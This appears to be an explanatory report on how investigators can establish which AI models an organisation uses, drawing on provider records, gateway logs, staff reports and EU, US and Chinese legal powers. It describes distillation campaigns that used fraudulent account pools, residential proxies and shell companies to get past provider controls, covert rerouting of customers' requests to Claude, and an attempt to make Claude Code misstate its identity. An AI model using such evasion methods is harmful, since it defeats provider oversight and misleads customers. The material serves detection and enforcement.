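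Lawmakers can avoid the problem by changing the offence. Under French copyright law, a subscriber who ignores repeated warnings can be fined for failing to secure the connection, even if somebody else shared the films. A contract or law could likewise require firms to block the banned chatbot on their networks, including the guest Wi-Fi. The flag would then be good evidence of a breach, no matter who was using the phone. But this rule would punish the firm for weak network controls, and the flag would still not show whether anyone there had used the chatbot for work.

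## What other evidence would show which AI an organisation uses?

The network manager who cleared the contractor relied on Wi-Fi records, a visitor book and a phone call. Investigators can often use ordinary records to answer other questions about AI use too, and in more detail than packets allow. But they have to find whoever holds the right record and get legal access to it, and the record may list the wrong customer or model.

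### The AI provider's records

When the contract-summarising program calls Claude, Anthropic's servers receive the account key, the name of the model and the text of the contract. Anthropic charges by the token, so it has to count the tokens each account uses with each model. Its records can therefore establish which model answered, which is difficult to determine with packet classifiers.

However, a provider's account records don't always show which organisation is using the service. An employee may pay for a subscription with a personal card and email address, and a reseller's customers may not appear in the records. A regulator also has to guess which providers to ask.

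Usage totals reveal little more than a phone bill does. Stored prompts reveal what staff typed, including anything they wrote about clients or patients.

### How Anthropic traced accounts to Chinese companies

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

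Anthropic linked the accounts by comparing their IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. An internet provider probably could not do the same, because much of the metadata sent with a prompt is encrypted.

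Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which used pools of accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. These accounts connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly identified account could serve several organisations at once.

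A single account may also look harmless. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made five or six requests a day, about as many as an ordinary user might make. Anthropic could recognise the campaign only by connecting the accounts.

These attributions come from Anthropic, a competitor of the accused companies. Anthropic has described its methods in general terms but has not published an error rate. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. American security agencies have since made similar accusations against these three companies and three others, including Alibaba. This gives Anthropic's account some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from AI companies.

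In 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It advises AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A start-up launching a popular product could match the first description, so these signals are better grounds for an identity check than for a ban. The advisory also recommends comparing activity across model providers, cloud companies and aggregators, because the accused companies spread their requests among all three. This would catch more evasion, but it would also make companies share information about innocent customers.

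### When the supplier secretly uses another model

An organisation's records can agree with one another and still name the wrong model. Moonshot sells access to its own model, Kimi. According to Anthropic, it secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Those customers' contracts, invoices and lists of AI systems would have named Kimi, and their gateways would have logged connections to Moonshot.

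Anthropic's records correctly showed which model was used but listed the wrong customer, because the requests came through fraudulent accounts. An investigator would have needed Moonshot's records or clues in the request itself to connect a request to Moonshot's customer.

Those requests contained many clues. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another, an engineer at a state-owned company, revealed working passwords or keys belonging to several major Chinese companies. Provider records can therefore expose people who have never used AI, such as the person on camera.

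Anthropic reports that DeepSeek made a similar substitution for only some users. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of particular coding tools, then sent selected users' requests to Claude. An inspector who questioned the model on DeepSeek's website might therefore have tested DeepSeek's own model while a programmer was getting answers from Claude. A text-based test such as LLMmap would have to use the same software and account as the organisation under investigation, and even then the result would apply only to the requests in the test.

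Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into identifying as a MiniMax product.

### Cloud companies and identity checks

A cloud company knows who rents its servers, how many chips they use and for how long. The bill normally also shows the model if the customer uses a hosted model service such as Bedrock, but it shows only the chips and hours if the customer installs its own model on rented chips. The monitors that researchers have proposed for data centres would not identify the customer.

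An identity check can confirm that a company exists without revealing who controls it. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to its parent to resell access to American models. A copy of the shell company's registration would probably have passed a basic check. Knowing who controls a customer matters for the American rule on remote computing, which depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

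According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but exempts shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. Those reports would help officials identify who received the chips, but not which models run on them.

### The organisation's own files and its staff

An organisation's contracts, invoices and inventory of AI systems are easy to read and can state what a system is for, which traffic records don't show. The EU AI Act does not require most companies to keep a general inventory, so not having one proves little. An honest inventory may still leave out free accounts, employees' private subscriptions or an AI feature that a software vendor added in an update.

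Gateway logs can reveal some of these omissions, since they record connections that management may not know about. But the organisation controls the logs and could delete records it doesn't want an inspector to see. The inspector can check the logs for gaps and compare them with invoices. Letting the organisation search its own logs for a fixed list of AI hostnames is less intrusive, but the inspector then has to trust the search.

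Employees may know things that are not in any file, for example that a recruitment firm ranks applicants with a chatbot it describes as a formatting tool. They may also be mistaken or bear a grudge, but a credible report makes a later flag from traffic analysis more trustworthy.

The EU has an anonymous reporting tool, but only for people professionally connected to certain AI providers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An employee of a firm that merely uses ChatGPT would probably have to contact a national authority instead. The EU's two other reporting channels require names. One of them is for companies that build products on another provider's model. The Commission keeps personal data from that channel for ten years after closing the file, and the accused company can get access to the file when it defends itself.

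| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can prove | How it can fail | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing records | AI provider | Account, model, dates, amount of use | False names, private accounts, resellers | Account holders; with prompts, also people they wrote about |
| Customer records | Cloud company | Who rented which chips or hosted model | Shell companies, models the customer installed | Customers and their owners |
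| Contracts, invoices, inventory | Organisation | Purchases and stated purpose | Unrecorded use, a supplier that switches models | Staff named in them |
| Gateway logs | Organisation | Which device contacted which service | Use elsewhere, hidden names, deleted entries | Staff and visitors |
| Staff report | Employee, then regulator | Purpose and everyday practice | Mistakes, grudges | The employee and anyone they name |
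| Answers to test questions | Inspector | The model that answered the test | Other users may get another model | Almost nobody |
| Traffic records | Internet provider | Contact with a service | VPNs, shared addresses, no purpose | Everyone who uses the connection |

### What EU investigators can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, could at first deal only informally with developers of general-purpose models. It has been able to compel them to cooperate since 2 August 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

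The office can demand the documentation these developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act (European Commission's *Article 91*). If that information is insufficient, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or the source code (European Commission's *Article 92*).

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

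These powers are much better for examining a model than for finding out who uses it. Neither article mentions customer lists. The AI Office would struggle to justify demanding the name of every company that uses a model, because it can only demand information that helps it assess the developer's own compliance.

The 2026 amendments added inspection powers over some AI systems. They mainly cover systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built by the developer of the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The office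 may use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act.

However, this regime does not cover a recruitment firm that merely uses ChatGPT, because the AI Office supervises users of these systems only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group (European Commission's *Article 75*). The firm's national authority is responsible instead, and can demand documents and make unannounced visits under EU market surveillance law. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days. This covers information about the model, but probably not a customer's billing records.

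The authority can often avoid this problem by asking the firm for its account records. Business accounts commonly let customers download their usage by date and model. The authority would then need the AI provider only to confirm that the download is complete and genuine.

Whether a company has to answer the AI Office depends on how the office asks. If it sends a "simple request", the company doesn't have to answer but can be fined for a false answer, so a false denial is riskier than silence. If the office adopts a formal decision instead, the company must answer, and it can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

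### American and Chinese powers over records

American investigators can get customer account details more directly. The Stored Communications Act lets agencies with subpoena powers obtain a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment from the online services it covers, without a judge's prior approval. Investigators would normally get a warrant for the prompts. The Act may not cover every AI API, because Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and remote data processing in mind.

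The Bureau of Industry and Security can also issue subpoenas and inspect business records in export investigations. Exporters generally have to keep records for five years, so evidence of a chip sale may still exist long after an internet provider has deleted its traffic logs.

China's interim measures on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and give officials the technical and data support they need. Like the EU's powers over model developers, these duties focus on providers rather than their customers. Chinese rules also require people to give their real identity for internet access and many online services, which makes it easier to link an account to a person.

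### When traffic adds something

Traffic records are most useful when the AI provider is abroad and won't cooperate. The AI Act, as amended in the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. But a provider with no staff or assets in the EU may ignore a request for account records. DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and it might respond to such a request in the same way. Evidence of use would then have to come from the organisation, its staff or the network.

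Network traffic can also contradict a company's claim that it uses no AI. An investigator needs a name, email address or other identifier that might belong to the company to search an AI provider's records. Searching network records requires only the company's public IP address and a list of AI services, so it can reveal a service that nobody has mentioned. Finding nothing doesn't confirm the company's claim, because employees may have used a VPN or a mobile phone.

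Regulators could also use traffic volume to check the amount of AI use a company declares. Suppose a company reports receiving a million tokens of text a month from one API. At an estimated 50 to 200 bytes per token, depending on how the text is delivered, that would be 50 to 200 megabytes. If the gateway recorded 20 gigabytes from that API, the company would need to explain the difference. It might have received images or left most of its use out of the report.

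### A staged inquiry

Suppose a defence supplier with 300 employees is allowed to use only approved AI services, and national law makes it a crime to send restricted documents to any other AI service. An engineer tells the regulator that colleagues paste design documents into an unapproved foreign chatbot.

The regulator first asks the company to declare every AI service it uses and to provide invoices and usage records. The company says it uses only Claude, through Amazon Bedrock. This step intrudes little on privacy, because most of the records concern purchases. It would miss any AI use that managers are hiding or don't know about.

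The regulator then asks the company to preserve its gateway logs and search the past 60 days for a list of AI hostnames, leaving out the guest Wi-Fi. The search finds 1,900 connections to the foreign chatbot from six computers in the engineering department. It finds none to Bedrock, because the company reaches Bedrock through a private link, so the lack of connections doesn't prove that the company's declaration was false. The search also reveals some of the working habits of the people at those six computers. It would miss phones on mobile networks, laptops at home and any logs the company had already deleted.

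If the managers now admit the use and hand over the six computers, the regulator doesn't need any more traffic data. But they might instead blame a browser extension that contacts the chatbot automatically.

The regulator next asks the providers. Amazon confirms the company's account and its monthly use of each model, but the chatbot's operator doesn't reply. The operator could have searched for accounts that used the company's email domain or public IP address. The IP search would also have returned visitors' personal accounts, so the regulator would have had to match connection times with the gateway logs. Asking for account names and usage totals before requesting any prompts would have limited the intrusion. Neither search would have found an engineer who used a private email address and worked from home.

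Because the suspected offence is a crime, the regulator can refer the case to prosecutors, who can ask a court for an order covering the company's internet connection. The internet provider has probably erased its older traffic data, so the order applies to the next 14 days. It covers only flow records of connections between the company's public address and the chatbot's addresses. The investigators don't need packet timings, because they already know the service. The records would still expose chatbot use by visitors and by employees asking private questions. They would miss connections through a VPN, a reseller or a mobile phone, and the engineers could stop using the chatbot if they heard about the order.

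The records show uploads of 310 megabytes, almost all during working hours. That is a lot for a browser extension that only checks in with its server, but it doesn't prove that anyone uploaded a design document. The personal-assistant agent that Bouazizi measured sent about 176 kilobytes per turn, so roughly 1,760 turns with such an agent would produce the same total. Investigators would have to examine the six computers to find out what the engineers sent. They could use the flow records, the engineer's report and the gateway logs to help persuade a judge to let them do so.
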